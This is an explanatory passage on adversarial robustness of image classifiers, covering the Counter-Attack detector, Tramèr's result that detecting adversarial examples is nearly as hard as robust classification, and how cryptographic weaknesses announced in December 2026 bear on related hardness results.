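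The four-pixel network returns "edge" when the brightness difference t is above 0.3 or below −0.3. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can change t by up to 0.2. Counter-Attack therefore accepts "flat" images only if t is between −0.1 and 0.1, accepts "edge" images only if t is above 0.5 or below −0.5, and rejects everything in between. Moving from an accepted "flat" image to an accepted "edge" image changes t by more than 0.4, so at least one pixel must change by more than 0.1, which is 2ε. For any classifier, two accepted inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, because the regions of radius ε around them can't overlap.

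A drawback of Counter-Attack is that it rejects unaltered inputs that lie near a boundary. For an ordinary image classifier at ε = 8/255, that means almost all unaltered inputs. For the average adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison (87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 53.4% under attack), Counter-Attack would reject at least 34% of all images even though the network labels them correctly.

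Counter-Attack also takes computing time. Marro and Lombardi's experiment used 45,000 core-hours, or about one core-hour for each combination of image and small network, although part of that went to heuristic attacks and to finding the nearest fooling input, which Counter-Attack doesn't need. On larger networks, the defender would also have to reject every input on which the solver timed out.

The defender can instead use a heuristic attack, which took about 0.7 seconds per combination at the faster settings in the same experiment. Every rejection is still justified, because the attack has found a real fooling input, but an accepted input is no longer guaranteed to be robust. An attacker can look for wrongly labelled inputs on which the defender's heuristic fails. A fast method that computes a safe distance never accepts a vulnerable input, but it may reject robust ones.

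### Detecting fooling inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

Counter-Attack is one of many detectors, which are classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector for changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, although the classifier may be extremely slow. Researchers had often assumed that detection was easier than robust classification.

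Suppose the detector labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. An attacker changes x to x′, at most ε/2 away. A new classifier built from the detector uses the detector's label for x′ if there is one. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts and uses that input's label. The search can't fail, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the label is correct. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

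The conversion also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, a detector can reject every input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This is Counter-Attack with half the radius. In Counter-Attack, accepted inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so here they are more than ε apart, and the detector handles changes up to ε.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved at least 75% robust accuracy at ε = 2.9 in the ℓ2 norm. That implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at ε = 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another supposedly detected changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different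 digit. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks adapted to the detector, and others later broke several of the detectors.

Proven robustness results fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and the best detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

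Tramèr's conversion keeps the amount of training data the same but not the computing time, so hardness results about computation do not carry over. Tramèr notes that the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, which are hard to learn robustly, might still have detectors that are easy to learn. The theorem also doesn't limit the signature-based classifier of Garg and colleagues, which is a detector that fast attackers can't fool. Inputs with forged signatures exist, and the unlimited search in Tramèr's conversion could find one and return the wrong label.

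### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Some of these results depend on cryptographic assumptions that looked less secure by the end of 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said these did not include the US standards institute NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, US agencies had said in a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

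Outsiders suspect the two older families of public-key cryptography, elliptic curves and RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using either family is affected. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the government's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. Neither company has confirmed these readings.

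A separate result from 30 November concerns lattices, the regular grids of points behind several post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out the order of events, and the companies say the two discoveries are unrelated. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Anthropic reported no improvement for ordinary computers, or for quantum computers on lattices without that structure.

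Degwekar and colleagues give a further task, in which a classifier must recognise codewords of a random code after an attacker has added noise. The task is hard under either of two assumptions, learning parity with noise (LPN) or learning with errors (LWE). Under each, no fast algorithm can tell noisy codewords from random strings. The task uses the unstructured form of LWE, so the new algorithm does not affect it.

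| Result | Assumption | Publicly known effect by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs are hard to attack (Garg and colleagues) | One-way functions that take exponential time to invert | None |
| Robust learning is hard, generator task (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues) | Quadratic residuosity | Fails if factoring is easy, which nobody has announced |
| Robust learning is hard, pseudorandom function task (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions | None |
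| Robust learning is hard, noisy codeword task (Degwekar and colleagues) | LPN or unstructured LWE | None |
| Counter-Attack is harder to fool than to run (Marro and Lombardi) | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | None |

None of these results depends on elliptic curves, and the signature task doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens one scheme, HAWK. A defender who had used HAWK would have to switch to another scheme, but the theorem would still hold.

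The signature task could still work even if public-key encryption were impossible. In a July comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, the cryptographer Matthew Green raised the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Digital signatures would still be possible there because they can be built from one-way functions alone.
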